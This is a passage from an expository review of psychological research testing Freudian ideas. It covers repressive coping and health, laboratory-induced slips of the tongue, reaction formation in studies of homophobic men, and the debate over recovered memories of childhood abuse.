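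Younger repressors also show signs of poorer health. Among 83 healthy male students in *Repressive coping and blood measures of disease risk*, repressors had higher fasting insulin and a less favourable balance of cholesterol before the researchers put them under any stress. The psychotherapy website GoodTherapy reports that a 2011 meta-analysis of repressive coping and physical disease by M. Mund and K. Mitte found that repressors had an 80% higher risk of at least elevated blood pressure. Mund and Mitte also found a link with cancer, but thought that repressive coping might be a consequence of the disease. Someone who has just received a diagnosis may well start to avoid frightening thoughts.

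Frequent bodily stress could damage the heart over many years, whatever caused it. These findings are therefore a reason to take repressors' physical reactions seriously, but not evidence that an excluded wish has turned into an illness.

Repressive coping is also sometimes associated with better mental health. Psychiatric News reported in 2002 on an Israeli study of heart attack patients, in which repressors were less likely than the other groups to develop post-traumatic stress disorder. Doctors diagnose that disorder largely from what patients tell them, so some repressors may have had symptoms they did not mention.

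Research on bereavement is harder to reconcile with the idea that avoided feelings return. Many theorists assumed that mourners had to work through their grief, and that those who did not would suffer later. In the 1990s, psychologists interviewed people whose husband or wife had died about six months earlier. Some reported little distress while talking about the death, although their hearts were beating faster. Over the following months, these people had fewer symptoms of grief than other mourners, and the researchers found no delayed reaction.

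## Slips of the tongue produced in the laboratory

Freud thought that excluded material could return in a single wrong word as well as in a symptom, and that this happened to healthy people every day. *Psychopathology of Everyday Life* (Freud, 1901) repeats a story about the president of the Austrian House of Deputies, who expected little good from a session and opened it by declaring it closed. Freud attributed the slip to the president's wish for the session to be over.

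The story came from Rudolf Meringer, a philologist who had published a collection of slips with Carl Mayer in 1895. Meringer also suspected a wish in this case, but pointed out that speakers often swap opposites because the two words are closely associated. He thought most slips happen because words and sounds in the same sentence interfere with one another. Freud agreed that such interference happens, but found hardly any slips in his own collection that it explained completely. He almost always found a disturbance from outside the sentence, either a particular unconscious thought or a more general motive. Reason (2000), in *Freudian slips revisited*, quotes a stricter statement from Freud's later lectures, that suppressing an intention to say something is the "indispensable condition" of a slip.

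Freud accepted even minor feelings as causes of slips. While reciting a rhyme to his daughter about an ape eating an apple, he once said "apel". The words are nearly alike and "apple" was coming up, which seems enough to explain the slip. But he was repeating the rhyme because his daughter had not been listening the first time, so he counted his impatience as part of the cause. He may have been right, since people in a hurry make more slips, but he knew that he was impatient. The president who opened a session by declaring it closed probably also knew that he was dreading it.

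### How to make people slip

Speakers make about one slip in every thousand words, and a listener seldom knows what was on the speaker's mind. In the 1970s the American researchers Bernard Baars and Michael Motley found a way to produce slips on demand, which the linguist Mark Liberman describes in Language Log's *Freudian slip of the week* (2024). People silently read pairs of words shown one after another, and at a signal they say the latest pair aloud. They might see "dart board", "dust bin" and "duck bill", in which the first word begins with *d* and the second with *b*. The signal then comes after "barn door", which reverses the order. Some people, used to *d* before *b*, say "darn bore".

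In the early experiments, people swapped the sounds on about 10 to 15% of such pairs. Because the experimenters chose the pairs, they knew in advance what each slip would be and could compare slips that were about equally easy to make but had different meanings. Nobody can do this with slips collected from conversation.

### Electric shocks and an attractive experimenter

In experiments published from 1979, Motley and Baars used this method to test whether people's situation affects which slips they make. Some of the participants, all male students, were attached to fake electrodes and believed they might receive a shock. Others were tested by a provocatively dressed woman. Some word pairs could turn into phrases about electricity, such as "shad bock" into "bad shock", and others into phrases about sex, such as "lood gegs" into "good legs". The men expecting a shock made more of the electrical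 slips, and the men with the female experimenter made more of the sexual ones.

According to Refinery29's *What It Really Means When You Have A Freudian Slip*, the men tested by the woman made about as many errors in total as men tested by an older man, though her presence changed what they said by mistake.

These results support part of what Freud believed, because a thought from outside the intended words influenced the error. But the men had not repressed the thought of an electric shock. They had heard about it minutes earlier and had good reason to be thinking about it, and probably few of them secretly wanted one. Since shocks and sex affected slips in the same way, both effects can be explained by priming, in which a topic on someone's mind makes related words easier to say. *Empirical evidence for a global workspace theory of voluntary control* describes a later experiment that also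 fits this explanation. Baars and a colleague put people in a depressed mood, which made them more likely to turn "deel fown" into "feel down".

Findings about personality fit Freud's theory better. In *Personality and Situational Influences upon Verbal Slips*, Baars, Motley and Camden (1979) found support for a prediction they drew from Freud, that slips depend on the speaker's character as well as the situation. Simply Psychology's *Freudian Slip (parapraxis)* mentions research that linked sexual slips with guilt about sex, although the researchers called the link only suggestive. Someone who feels guilty about sexual thoughts has a motive for keeping them out of awareness, so Freud would expect those thoughts to show up in slips. However, a man who is anxious about sex may also think about it more, especially in front of a provocatively dressed stranger, or may be consciously trying hard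 not to think about it. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to find men who were just as preoccupied with sex but did not feel guilty about it.

### A check before speaking

In 1975, Baars, Motley and Donald MacKay reported that people made slips that formed real words about twice as often as slips that formed nonsense. They concluded that the mind checks a phrase before the person says it and stops most of the nonsense, a process they called prearticulatory editing.

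Later they tested whether the check also stops embarrassing phrases. "Tool kits" can turn into an obscene phrase, while "tool carts" can turn only into a harmless one. *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring*, a 2020 review, reports that people made fewer obscene slips than harmless ones. Their skin's electrical response also rose on the risky pairs, even when they spoke correctly. Baars took this as a sign of surprise, which suggests that people had formed the obscene phrase internally and caught it in time. In a brain-imaging study, part of the right frontal lobe that helps stop actions was more active on such pairs.

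*Slips of the tongue in patients with Gilles de la Tourette syndrome* (2024) found the same pattern, with fewer obscene slips than neutral ones and slower correct answers on risky pairs. The patients made slightly more obscene slips than the comparison group, as one might expect given that some people with Tourette syndrome shout obscenities, but the difference could easily be chance.

The check resembles Freud's door-keeper, who inspects impulses and turns some back. But it stops meaningless syllables as well as obscenities, so its purpose cannot be only to protect people from distress. The phrase has also existed for less than a second when the check stops it. The experimenter prompted it by choosing the words "tool kits", and it need not be related to the reader's wishes.

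It is also unclear how far the check is unconscious. In a French study, 120 people rated how taboo word pairs were on a scale from 1 to 7. Harmless pairs that could turn into obscene phrases scored 1.5, and those that could turn only into other harmless phrases scored 1.3. The difference is small, but it suggests that some readers notice the possible obscene phrase and take care to avoid saying it.

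### The French experiment

Those ratings were part of an attempt to measure repression more directly. Thieffry, Olyff and colleagues (2023), in *Running away from phonological ambiguity, we stumble upon our words*, tested 55 psychology students in Brussels, 47 of them women. Each student read 32 pairs that could turn into taboo phrases and 32 that could turn into neutral ones. The students also took three tests of defensiveness:

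1. In one, they chose which of two figures looked more like a third. Choosing a figure because it had the same parts, though in a different arrangement, counted as a sign of the loose, associative thinking that Freud called primary process.
2. In another, they chose which of two words was more like a given word. One option reversed its sounds, as "tonne" reverses "note", and the other was unrelated. Choosing the unrelated word counted as avoiding ambiguity, which the researchers treated as an inhibiting defence equivalent to repression.
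3. The last was the Marlowe–Crowne scale, the questionnaire that also helps to identify repressors.

The students made only 37 slips in 3,520 trials, about 1%. Of these, 21 were taboo and 16 neutral, so the expected shortage of taboo slips did not appear. The first two tests together explained about a quarter of the variation in how often students slipped, but they did not predict other speech errors. The 30 students who scored higher on the Marlowe–Crowne scale made 26 slips, 16 of them taboo, while the 25 who scored lower made 11, 5 of them taboo.

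Thieffry and colleagues concluded that slips are products of defence, as Freud had said. But the first two tests predicted only the neutral slips, which the researchers explained by proposing two kinds of censorship. The first, which they called suppression, is a late check, conscious or nearly so, that stops phrases everyone finds embarrassing. The second, repression, they argued, concerns private meanings, so it shows up in the supposedly neutral phrases. "Purple lighthouse" might be taboo to someone who once had a nasty experience in a lighthouse. Thieffry, Fernandes and colleagues defend the same interpretation in a 2025 conference poster, *Laboratory induced slips*.

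This explanation came after the result, and nobody asked the students what lighthouses meant to them. If the tests had predicted the sexual slips instead, that would have looked like even better support for Freud. Popper criticised psychoanalysis for fitting opposite results in this way. The word test may also measure something other than defence, since a student who prefers an unrelated word to a reversed one may just pay less attention to how words sound.

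The results are also fragile. Thirty-three of the students made no slips. One vulgar phrase for oral sex produced nine of the 21 taboo slips, probably because *b* and *p* sound alike, and three phrases, including that one, produced 17. The Marlowe–Crowne scale was unreliable in this sample, with an internal consistency of 0.49, when researchers usually want at least 0.7. The difference between the scale's high and low scorers was barely significant.

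Students failed to answer on 30 taboo trials but only seven neutral ones, which did seem to fit an internal check. However, one student accounted for 13 of the 37 silences, most of them on taboo trials, and fell silent soon after blurting out an obscene phrase. That looks more like deliberate caution than an unconscious defence.

Other recent experiments have also produced few slips, and their results conflict on whether taboo slips are rarer. Motley told the French team that he too had found it difficult to produce slips with a computer. His original machine made a regular "ka-chunk" as the words went by, and he thought the rhythm might have been important to the technique.

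### Slips without a motive

Most psychologists of language explain slips as errors in how people put sentences together. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example "this spring has a seat in it", where the speaker has swapped two nouns but the sentence is still grammatical. In 1971 the linguist Victoria Fromkin showed that slips generally follow linguistic rules, with consonants replacing consonants and nouns usually replacing nouns. A speaker who says "par cark" for "car park" has swapped two consonants in an otherwise correct plan for the phrase.

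In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Dell turned this into a working model in which words and sounds form a network. Each active item passes some of its activation to the items connected to it, and the most active candidate fills each place in the sentence. Someone about to say "barn door" is preparing both words, so *b* and *d* are active together. Usually *b* fills the first place, but a little noise, or several earlier pairs beginning with *d*, can make *d* more active than *b*. The model made the kinds of errors people make, in similar proportions, with no special mechanism for producing them.

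Dell's approach can also explain, without an editor, why slips tend to form real words. The sounds of "darn" activate the word "darn", which in turn strengthens its sounds, whereas a nonsense syllable gets no such help. Baars disagreed, because the preference for real words disappeared when people read only nonsense and returned when he mixed real words in, which suggested a check that could be switched off and on. But *Lexical Bias in Phonological Speech Errors* found that the presence of real words made word slips more common without making nonsense slips rarer, which does not fit an editor well. The paper also suggests that people in these experiments may sometimes misread the words on the screen rather than make a slip of the tongue.

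Obscene slips are harder to explain by activation alone. Obscene words are real words, so the network should activate them as much as any others. If obscene slips really are rarer than other slips, some process probably checks what a phrase means before the speaker says it.

The Cornell Daily Sun's *Prof. Dell Explains Slips of Tongue* (2005) reported Dell's view that Freudian slips do not exist. Liberman, who defines them as errors that reveal an unexpressed thought, says that Motley's experiments produced genuine ones. Freud's own definition was much closer to the one Dell rejected. *Speech errors* (1981) more fairly criticizes the models of Fromkin and others for being based almost entirely on errors that arise inside the planned sentence and for barely addressing interference from another thought. An activation model can allow for such interference, since even a conscious worry about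 an electric shock would partly activate the word "shock" in advance.

### Freud's examples reconsidered

The Italian philologist Sebastiano Timpanaro argued in *The Freudian Slip*, published in Italian in 1974, that Freud had overlooked ordinary explanations for slips. Timpanaro knew from studying manuscripts that copyists make predictable mistakes, such as dropping an unusual word or replacing it with a more familiar one. He thought people quoting from memory make the same kinds of mistakes.

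In one of Freud's best-known examples, a young man left out *aliquis*, "someone", when quoting a line of Virgil in which Dido calls for an avenger to arise from her bones. Freud asked for his associations, which went from "liquid" to saints and then to a miracle in which a saint's dried blood turns liquid. The young man then admitted that he was afraid a woman had missed her period. Timpanaro replied that *aliquis* is the easiest word in the line to forget, because its grammar is odd and the line makes sense without it. He also showed that other words could have led to the same fear. Forgetting *exoriare*, "arise", for example, would have suggested birth straight away.

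The young man may well have been worried about a pregnancy, but finding that worry at the end of a chain of associations does not show that it caused his lapse, because almost any chain will reach a pressing worry sooner or later. Ordinary slips are also so common that some will look meaningful by chance. A speaker who makes one or two per thousand words will make thousands in a year, and people remember the embarrassing ones.

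When a telling word slips out, we can reasonably conclude that the word was active in the speaker's mind and that any check failed to stop it. Often the speaker could have said why it was active. Evidence of a repressed wish would have to show that the speaker had the wish before the slip and did not know about it. In 1992 Baars and three colleagues reported trying to create these conditions by using hypnosis to give people an inner conflict and then testing them for slips that matched it. They found only faint associations and acknowledged serious flaws in their methods.

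## Experiments on overcorrection as a sign of a hidden opposite

Reaction formation is the display of an impulse's opposite. One of Freud's examples was a woman who is especially tender towards her children because she unconsciously hates them. Simply Psychology explains that Freud held in 1926 that such a display takes continuous effort. It is supposed to be recognizable by its excess, as when tenderness is anxious or disgust is too loud.

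Even people who have never read Freud infer a hidden vice from an exaggerated virtue. Freud claimed that a hidden impulse can cause such a display, but the display may have other causes too. To conclude that a particular display hides an impulse, we need to know how many people behave the same way sincerely, and we need evidence of the impulse apart from the display. Without that separate evidence, the theory would explain hatred and tenderness equally well. Researchers have mostly looked for it in men who dislike homosexuality, because sexual arousal has physical signs.

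### Arousal in homophobic men

In *Is homophobia associated with homosexual arousal?* (1996), Adams, Wright and Lohr studied 64 young men who said they were exclusively heterosexual. The researchers classed 35 of them as homophobic and 29 as non-homophobic, based on a questionnaire about their feelings towards gay people. Each man watched three explicit films in private, one showing sex between a man and a woman, one between two women and one between two men. A gauge recorded changes in the circumference of his penis, and he rated his arousal after each film.

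Both groups responded to the films with women in them. Only the homophobic group showed a reliable average increase during the film of two men. Scientific American's *Single, Angry, Straight Male... Seeks Same?*, a column by the psychologist Jesse Bering, gives the proportions:

| Response to the film of two men | Homophobic men | Non-homophobic men |
|---|---|---|
| Less than moderate | 20% | 66% |
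| Moderate (6–12 mm) | 26% | 10% |
| Definite (more than 12 mm) | 54% | 24% |

The homophobic men still rated their arousal during this film about as low as the other men did. Adams and colleagues concluded that homophobic men are either unaware of their arousal or deny it. Only being unaware of it would be repression in Freud's sense, and the experiment could not show which was the case.

Adams and colleagues also offered an explanation that involves no hidden desire. Other researchers had found that anxiety can increase sexual arousal, and the film may have made the homophobic men anxious. The psychologist Brian Meier and his colleagues took up this idea in 2006, pointing out that nobody thinks people with a fear of spiders secretly desire them. Bering replied that he could find no evidence that anxiety alone gives a man an erection, only that it strengthens a response to something already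 arousing. This is a good answer to the comparison with spiders, but the men were watching explicit sex, which may have aroused them a little regardless of who was taking part, and anxiety could have strengthened that arousal.

A later study gives some reason to doubt the anxiety explanation. Its co-author Karen Blair told PsyPost (2017) that even men low in prejudice had a small physical stress response to seeing two men show affection. If most heterosexual men find such scenes stressful, stress may not explain why the homophobic group responded differently in the 1996 study. However, that study used explicit film, a much stronger stimulus than a public display of affection.

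Adams was less cautious in the press. "These guys despise in others what they see in themselves," he told The Spokesman-Review. The British campaign group OutRage! reported in *Most Homophobes are Gay* that 80% of homophobic men have secret homosexual feelings, and it invited 20 members of parliament to take the test. The figure combines the moderate and definite responses. By the same standard, about a third of the non-homophobic men had such feelings too, so either the feelings are very common or the gauge also measures something else.

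Adams and other researchers at the University of Georgia later tested 52 men for aggression. The men all watched a film of two men having sex, then played a rigged game in which they could give electric shocks to a fictitious opponent. According to Scientific American, homophobic men gave stronger and longer shocks than other men when they thought the opponent was gay, but not when they thought he was straight. Ordinary dislike of gay men would also produce this result.

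### Eyes, pupils and reaction times

Other researchers have looked for hidden attraction with less intrusive measures, and their results conflict. Mahaffey, Bryan and colleagues measured how hard 132 men blinked when startled while viewing sexually explicit material (*In Search of the Defensive Function of Sexual Prejudice*, 2011). People usually blink harder when looking at something unpleasant. The more prejudiced men responded less positively but showed no sign of a defensive reaction. The researchers concluded that current methods could not easily show that there are men whose prejudice comes from hidden attraction.

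Cheval, Radel and colleagues (2016), in *Homophobia*, found a result closer to Freud's prediction, but only in some men. They had 38 heterosexual men move a small figure on a screen towards or away from images, to measure any impulsive tendency to approach homosexual ones. They then tracked the men's eyes as they looked at photographs. Homophobic men looked longer at homosexual than at heterosexual photographs only if they had scored high on the approach task. This fits the idea that a hidden attraction lies behind some men's homophobia, though with only 38 men in the study, the high-scoring homophobic group must have been small.

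People can partly control where they look, so the next experiment measured their pupils, which widen involuntarily. Cheval (2016), in *Homophobia Is Related to a Low Interest in Sexuality in General*, reports that homophobic men's pupils widened less than other men's at both heterosexual and homosexual images, and that homosexual images had no special effect on them. The earlier experiment also found that homophobic men spent less time looking at sexual photographs in general. Both results suggest that some homophobic men are uncomfortable with sex of any kind, or uninterested in it.

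However, pupil size is an ambiguous measure because, as *Pupillary responses to static images of men and women* explains, pupils widen at both pleasant and unpleasant pictures. In one of that study's experiments, heterosexual men's pupils widened more at nude men than at nude women. If Cheval had found a strong response to homosexual images, it could therefore have meant disgust.

Brain Blogger's *New Evidence of Homophobes’ Secret Attraction for Men* (2016) suggests that some homophobic men may manage stress well enough to hide their attraction to men from tests. That is possible, but it would make the theory harder to refute.

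The largest body of evidence for reaction formation comes from Weinstein, Ryan and colleagues, in *Parental Autonomy Support and Discrepancies Between Implicit and Explicit Sexual Identities* (2012). They ran four studies with a total of 643 students, nearly three-quarters of them women. A computer flashed "me" or "others" for 35 milliseconds, and the students then sorted words and pictures as "gay" or "straight". Students who sorted gay items quickly and straight items slowly after "me" received a high score for what the researchers called implicit gay orientation.

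In all four studies, students who described themselves as relatively straight were more homophobic if they had a high implicit score. In one study they were also more opposed to policies such as gay marriage. In another, they completed word fragments with more aggressive words after a subliminal flash of the word "gay". But the combination of self-description and implicit score explained only 3 to 7% of the variation in homophobia.

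Weinstein and colleagues thought that children of controlling and homophobic parents learn to shut out attraction to their own sex. Students who remembered such fathers generally showed the weakest match between their implicit scores and what they said about themselves, but the results for mothers were inconsistent. The researchers acknowledge that these are correlations and that homophobic students may misremember their upbringing.

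It is also unclear what the reaction-time score measures. In a preliminary test with 49 people, gay participants scored higher than straight ones. In another with 92 people, high scorers chose to see slightly more photographs of attractive people of their own sex. But among the straight participants in the first test, the score did not reliably predict where they placed themselves on a scale from straight to gay. The researchers had expected this because they thought some of these participants would be denying a gay orientation. The score may instead work badly for people who call themselves straight, the group the theory depends on. A student who fears being taken for gay might also connect "me" with "gay" quickly without feeling any same-sex desire.

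The psychologists Cara MacInnis and Gordon Hodson used a different reaction-time test in 2013 and found no sign that hidden attraction made people homophobic. Women with more implicit attraction to their own sex viewed gay people more favourably. Jarrett (2015) describes a later study in which they looked for another explanation of heterosexual men's prejudice against gay men. They argued that men are on average more willing than women to accept some groups ranking above others.

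These later experiments make Freud's explanation of the 1996 finding less likely, because a strong hidden attraction should have shown up more consistently on other measures. They do not refute the finding itself, since none of them measured erections.

### Making up for an accusation

Overcorrection is easier to produce when researchers threaten people's view of themselves. In 1973 Donald Dutton and Robert Lake showed pictures of interracial scenes to white students who considered themselves unprejudiced. They gave some of the students false readings of their bodily responses that suggested the students were racist. On the way out, each student met a Black or white beggar. The students whose readings suggested racism gave more to the Black beggar than the other students did, but no more to the white one.

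Weinstein and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence of reaction formation. However, Dutton and Lake randomly chose which students to accuse of racism, so the accusation caused the extra generosity, and the students who gave more were probably no more racist than the rest. A Freudian could reply that most white students had some hidden prejudice and that the accusation stirred it up. Even so, an observer could not have used the gift alone to identify the more prejudiced students.

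Dutton and Vicki Lennox later found that the effect could wear off quickly. Threatened students who had given money to a Black beggar then offered less time to a campaign for better race relations than those who had not had the chance to give. The small gift was apparently enough to reassure them. If they had been holding down a lasting impulse, as in Freud's theory, they should still have needed a defence against it after giving.

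In 1980, Steven Sherman and Larry Gorkin used a riddle in which a father dies in a car crash that injures his son, and the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is "my son". People who do not realise that the surgeon is the boy's mother may feel they have shown a sexist assumption. Those who held egalitarian views but failed the riddle then favoured the woman more strongly in a dispute about hiring. They knew what they had done wrong, so this is a poor example of an unconscious process.

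Johnson, Gaertner and Dovidio describe mixed results from research on white bystanders in emergencies. In some experiments the bystanders discriminated against Black victims, while in others they helped Black victims as much as white victims or more. Overcorrection seems to occur only in particular settings, such as when people feel that their fairness is in doubt.

Roy Baumeister, Karen Dale and Kristin Sommer reviewed such experiments in *Freudian Defense Mechanisms and Empirical Findings in Modern Social Psychology* (1998). They found good evidence that people overcorrect, and counted reaction formation among the best-supported of the seven defences they examined. But they explained it mainly as a way of protecting self-esteem. People who are told something bad about themselves try to disprove it, and they may try whether or not it is true.

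The evidence for displacement and sublimation was much weaker. In displacement, a person redirects an impulse from its original target to a safer one, as when someone angry with an employer shouts at a child. The reviewers found that anger and excitement can carry over from one situation to the next, but they found little evidence that people redirect a blocked impulse to a substitute target. They found no evidence for sublimation, in which people channel impulses into higher aims. These two defences most clearly require an impulse to keep its force and come out in another way.

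The reviewers accepted that people see their own unwanted traits in others, which is called projection, but suspected that this was a side effect of trying not to think about those traits. *Evidence that projection of a feared trait can serve a defensive function* (2003) reports that projection can be a defence in itself. Researchers told some participants that they were high in repressed anger, and those participants rated another person as especially angry. Angry words also came to mind less readily after they had a chance to make this judgement. As in the experiments on prejudice, the researchers supplied the unwelcome feedback, so the participants did not need to have any repressed anger.

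### How often disapproval hides desire

Newspapers report on politicians and preachers who campaign against homosexuality and are then caught having sex with men. Such cases show that fierce disapproval and same-sex desire can go together, but they reveal little about how often this happens, because a sincere campaigner's private life is not news. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a man who disapproves has a hidden desire. It needs three rates:

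1. The proportion of men with a hidden desire for other men. Nobody knows this. In an online sample of 1,050 men described in ISSM's *Study Explores Explicit and Implicit Assessments of Nonheterosexuality and Androphilia*, between 6.3% and 11.4% were homosexual by their own ratings, depending on the region. Suppose that another 5% of men who call themselves heterosexual have a desire they hide.
2. The proportion of those men who strongly disapprove of homosexuality. Suppose it is 80%, which is generous to Freud's theory.
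3. The proportion of all other heterosexual men who strongly disapprove. Suppose it is 40%. This is close to a 2007 survey that Weinstein and colleagues cite, in which more than four in ten Americans said society should reject homosexuality.

Out of 1,000 men who call themselves heterosexual, 50 then have a hidden desire, and 40 of these disapprove. Of the other 950, 380 disapprove. That makes 420 disapproving men, of whom 40 have a hidden desire:

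(0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.40) = 0.04 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 0.095

So 9.5% of the men who disapprove have a hidden desire, and anyone who accuses a disapproving man of hiding one will be wrong about nine times out of ten. Disapproval is still some evidence, since it raises the probability from 5% to 9.5%. The result depends mostly on how common sincere disapproval is:

| Other men who strongly disapprove | Disapproving men with a hidden desire |
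|---|---|
| 40% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 2% | 68% |

The result also depends on the first assumption. If a fifth of the men had a hidden desire and 40% of the others disapproved, a third of the disapproving men would have that desire. OutRage! would presumably put the figure far higher, but only by treating every moderate response to an explicit film as a sign of hidden desire.

A defender of Freud could say that the theory concerns exaggerated disapproval, which is rarer than ordinary disapproval. That could move the calculation towards the bottom of the table, but only if someone defines "exaggerated" in advance and finds that few sincere people meet the definition. Many sincere people probably will meet it where a religion or political movement rewards loud condemnation.

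## Surveys, follow-up studies and experiments on recovered memories of abuse

Freud soon gave up his early theory about childhood abuse, but in the 1980s many American therapists adopted a similar one. They believed that depression, eating disorders and other troubles could come from sexual abuse that a patient had repressed, and that remembering the abuse would help. Their patients began to report recovered memories of events, usually abuse, that they said they had been unable to recall for years.

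Therapists tried to find these memories through hypnosis, dream interpretation, guided imagery and age regression, in which patients imagine themselves back in childhood. A popular self-help book, *The Courage to Heal*, described symptoms that supposedly pointed to forgotten abuse. Some patients accused their parents, and many American states extended the time limits for legal action over childhood abuse.

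In 1990 a jury convicted George Franklin of murdering an eight-year-old girl in 1969, based on a memory that his daughter Eileen said she had recovered. A judge overturned the conviction in 1995, partly because of doubts about hypnosis, and prosecutors decided not to retry him. Eileen had also accused him of two other murders, but DNA evidence later linked both to a different man, who was convicted. In 1994 another father, Gary Ramona, successfully sued the therapists who had treated his daughter for bulimia and depression, claiming that they had implanted false memories of abuse. By then psychologists and therapists were arguing so bitterly about such cases that people called the dispute the memory wars.

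### Following up documented abuse

When adults say that they once forgot being abused, researchers usually cannot check whether the abuse happened. *Recall of Childhood Trauma* (Williams, 1994) solved this problem by starting with hospital records. Between 1973 and 1975, a hospital in a large north-eastern American city examined 206 girls aged 12 or younger after reports of sexual abuse, and researchers recorded the details. About 17 years later, interviewers traced many of them and asked about their lives, with 14 detailed questions about sexual experiences in childhood. The interviewers did not know what was in the records, and they told the women only that the study was about people who had received care at the hospital.

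Of the 129 women whose interviews Williams analysed, 38% did not mention the recorded abuse or any other abuse by the same person. She thought most of them had forgotten it. They seemed willing to discuss the subject, since 68% described other childhood sexual abuse, the same proportion as among the women who mentioned the recorded abuse.

One woman calmly said that nobody had ever abused her. She then mentioned an uncle who had molested a little boy, and said the boy's mother had stabbed the uncle to death. She thought this had happened before she was born. According to the records, the uncle had abused her too, when she was four, and he died after she told her mother.

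This woman had probably forgotten, but others may have chosen not to tell, even if they spoke freely about another assault. Williams did not tell the women about any abuse they had left out, so she could not ask whether they remembered it. Many of them may have remembered some abuse but not the incident that took them to hospital. Only 12% of the whole sample left out the recorded abuse and said that nobody had ever sexually abused them.

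Age explains some of the forgetting. Adults remember very little from their first three years, whatever happened to them, and 55% of the women abused at three or younger did not report the abuse. But 62% of those abused between four and six did not report it either, nor did 28% of those abused at seven or older. Williams reasonably concluded that early childhood amnesia could not be the whole explanation, though older children also forget things in ordinary ways, especially events they did not understand.

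Gail Goodman and her colleagues found much less forgetting. In *A prospective study of memory for child sexual abuse* (2003), they interviewed 175 people whose abuse had come to the attention of American prosecutors in the 1980s, and 81% reported the abuse to the interviewers. People were more likely to report it if they had been older when it ended, if their mothers had supported them, and if the abuse had been more severe. The last result fits poorly with the theory of repression, under which one would expect people to forget the most distressing memories first.

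Freyd (2003), in *Memory for Abuse*, questioned how much a sample of prosecuted cases could show about other victims. Children in such cases talk to police and lawyers, and sometimes testify, which helps them remember the abuse. Freyd's theory is that children have a special reason to shut out abuse by someone they depend on. Williams's results fit this theory, since 47% of the women abused by relatives did not report the abuse, compared with 18% of those abused by strangers. But the difference could also arise because families discuss attacks by strangers more openly, and Goodman's group found no link between reporting and the victim's relationship to the abuser.

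### Implanting a memory

Critics of recovered-memory therapy suspected that it could create memories of events that had never happened. In 1995 Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell published an experiment that tested whether such memories could be created. They gave 24 people descriptions of four childhood events, all presented as coming from an older relative. Three of the events were real, but the researchers had invented the fourth, in which the participant got lost in a shopping mall. After a written questionnaire and two interviews, six people (25%) seemed to remember the invented event at least partly.

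The experiment became famous, and expert witnesses cited it in court, although it was very small and the researchers had not clearly defined what counted as a partial memory. *Lost in the mall again* (Murphy, Dawson and colleagues, 2023) repeated it in Ireland with 123 people and a plan published in advance. One participant read that at age five they had run ahead to a shop's sweets aisle, lost their mother and started crying, and that an elderly lady had helped. Interviewers encouraged people who remembered little to keep thinking, because more might come back.

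The researchers judged that 35% of participants had formed a false memory. But Szojka, Block and La Rooy (2025), in *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?*, point out that far fewer participants said they remembered the event. The share with a false memory depends heavily on the standard:

| Standard for a false memory | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Researchers judged the memory full or partial | 35% |
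| The participant reported remembering the event | 14% |
| Researchers judged the memory full | 8% |
| Stricter standard in a later reanalysis | 4% |

The 4% comes from Bernice Andrews and Chris Brewin, who reanalysed the Irish data and counted how many of six main details each person recalled. People with a supposed false memory clearly recalled an average of only 1.5. About half of them also described something that might really have happened, such as getting lost in a different shop. Andrews and Brewin excluded these cases, required people to recall some main details and considered whether they said they remembered the event. In *People Likely Aren’t as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought* (2025), they conclude that implanting a memory is probably much harder than earlier research had suggested.

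Wade and colleagues reply in *Still Lost in the Mall* that people always reconstruct memories, so a false one may well contain pieces of real experience. This is a good objection to the 4% figure, because a patient's false memory of abuse could also draw on a real bedroom and uncle. But the 35% figure includes people who did not think they remembered anything. Both codings were also rather unreliable. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between coders and 0 means chance-level agreement, scores fell as low as 0.60 in the Irish study and 0.49 in the reanalysis.

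Some participants may really have got lost without their relatives knowing or remembering. Murphy and colleagues excluded 63 people, about a third of those who started the study, because a relative thought they might have got lost. Getting lost is evidently an ordinary event, so the results are hard to apply to abuse. Szojka and colleagues cite an experiment in which children were much more likely to accept a false memory of getting lost than one of receiving an enema.

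A follow-up study of childhood genital contact by Goldfarb and colleagues (2018) is also somewhat reassuring. Almost half of the adults interviewed reported the documented contact, and nobody falsely reported a chargeable offence, even when a childhood interviewer had suggested one. However, Wade and colleagues think that laboratory experiments may underestimate the danger of false memories, because a patient in therapy may spend months trying to remember abuse with someone who firmly believes it happened. Researchers cannot ethically test this by trying to implant a memory of sexual abuse, so the experiments show that suggestion can create false memories but not how often therapists have done so.

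### Looking for other evidence of the abuse

Researchers can also judge recovered memories by asking other people who might know what happened. Geraerts, Schooler and colleagues did this in *The Reality of Recovered Memories* (2007) for 128 people who had answered newspaper advertisements and reported childhood sexual abuse. Some had always remembered the abuse, while others said they had once been completely unaware of it.

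Two researchers interviewed possible witnesses without knowing which kind of memory each participant had. They counted the abuse as corroborated if someone had learned of it within a week, if someone else reported abuse by the same person, or if the abuser confessed.

| How the person remembered the abuse | People | Corroborated |
|---|---|---|
| Always remembered it | 71 | 45% |
| Recovered the memory outside therapy | 41 | 37% |
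| Recovered the memory in therapy | 16 | 0% |

The difference between the first two groups could easily be due to chance, so memories that returned outside therapy seemed about as trustworthy as memories that people had always had. People who recovered memories in therapy were also much less surprised by them. This fits the idea that they had come to expect such memories, although people who already suspected abuse might both seek therapy and be less surprised.

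Sixteen people is a small group. If 37% of their memories could have been corroborated, the chance of corroborating none of the sixteen would be less than one in a thousand, but if the true rate were 17%, it would be about one in twenty. The study therefore gives good evidence that corroboration was rarer for memories recovered in therapy. It does not show that all of those memories were false, because abuse usually happens in secret, and researchers found no corroboration for more than half of the people who had always remembered it.

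*Tilting at Windmills* (Brewin, 2020) discusses surveys in the United States and France that found recovered memories in many kinds of therapy. In the French survey, they were most likely in behaviour therapy, which has no concept of repression. Patients in that survey had also raised the subject of repressed memories more often than their therapists had. When a memory returns during therapy, therefore, the therapist has not necessarily suggested it. Talking about childhood may remind people of things they had forgotten.

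### People who withdrew their claims

Some people who accused a relative of abuse later decided that it had never happened. Psychologists call them retractors. Otgaar, Mangiulli and colleagues (2025), in *The recovery and retraction of memories of abuse*, found 17 articles about them, ten of which reported empirical studies.

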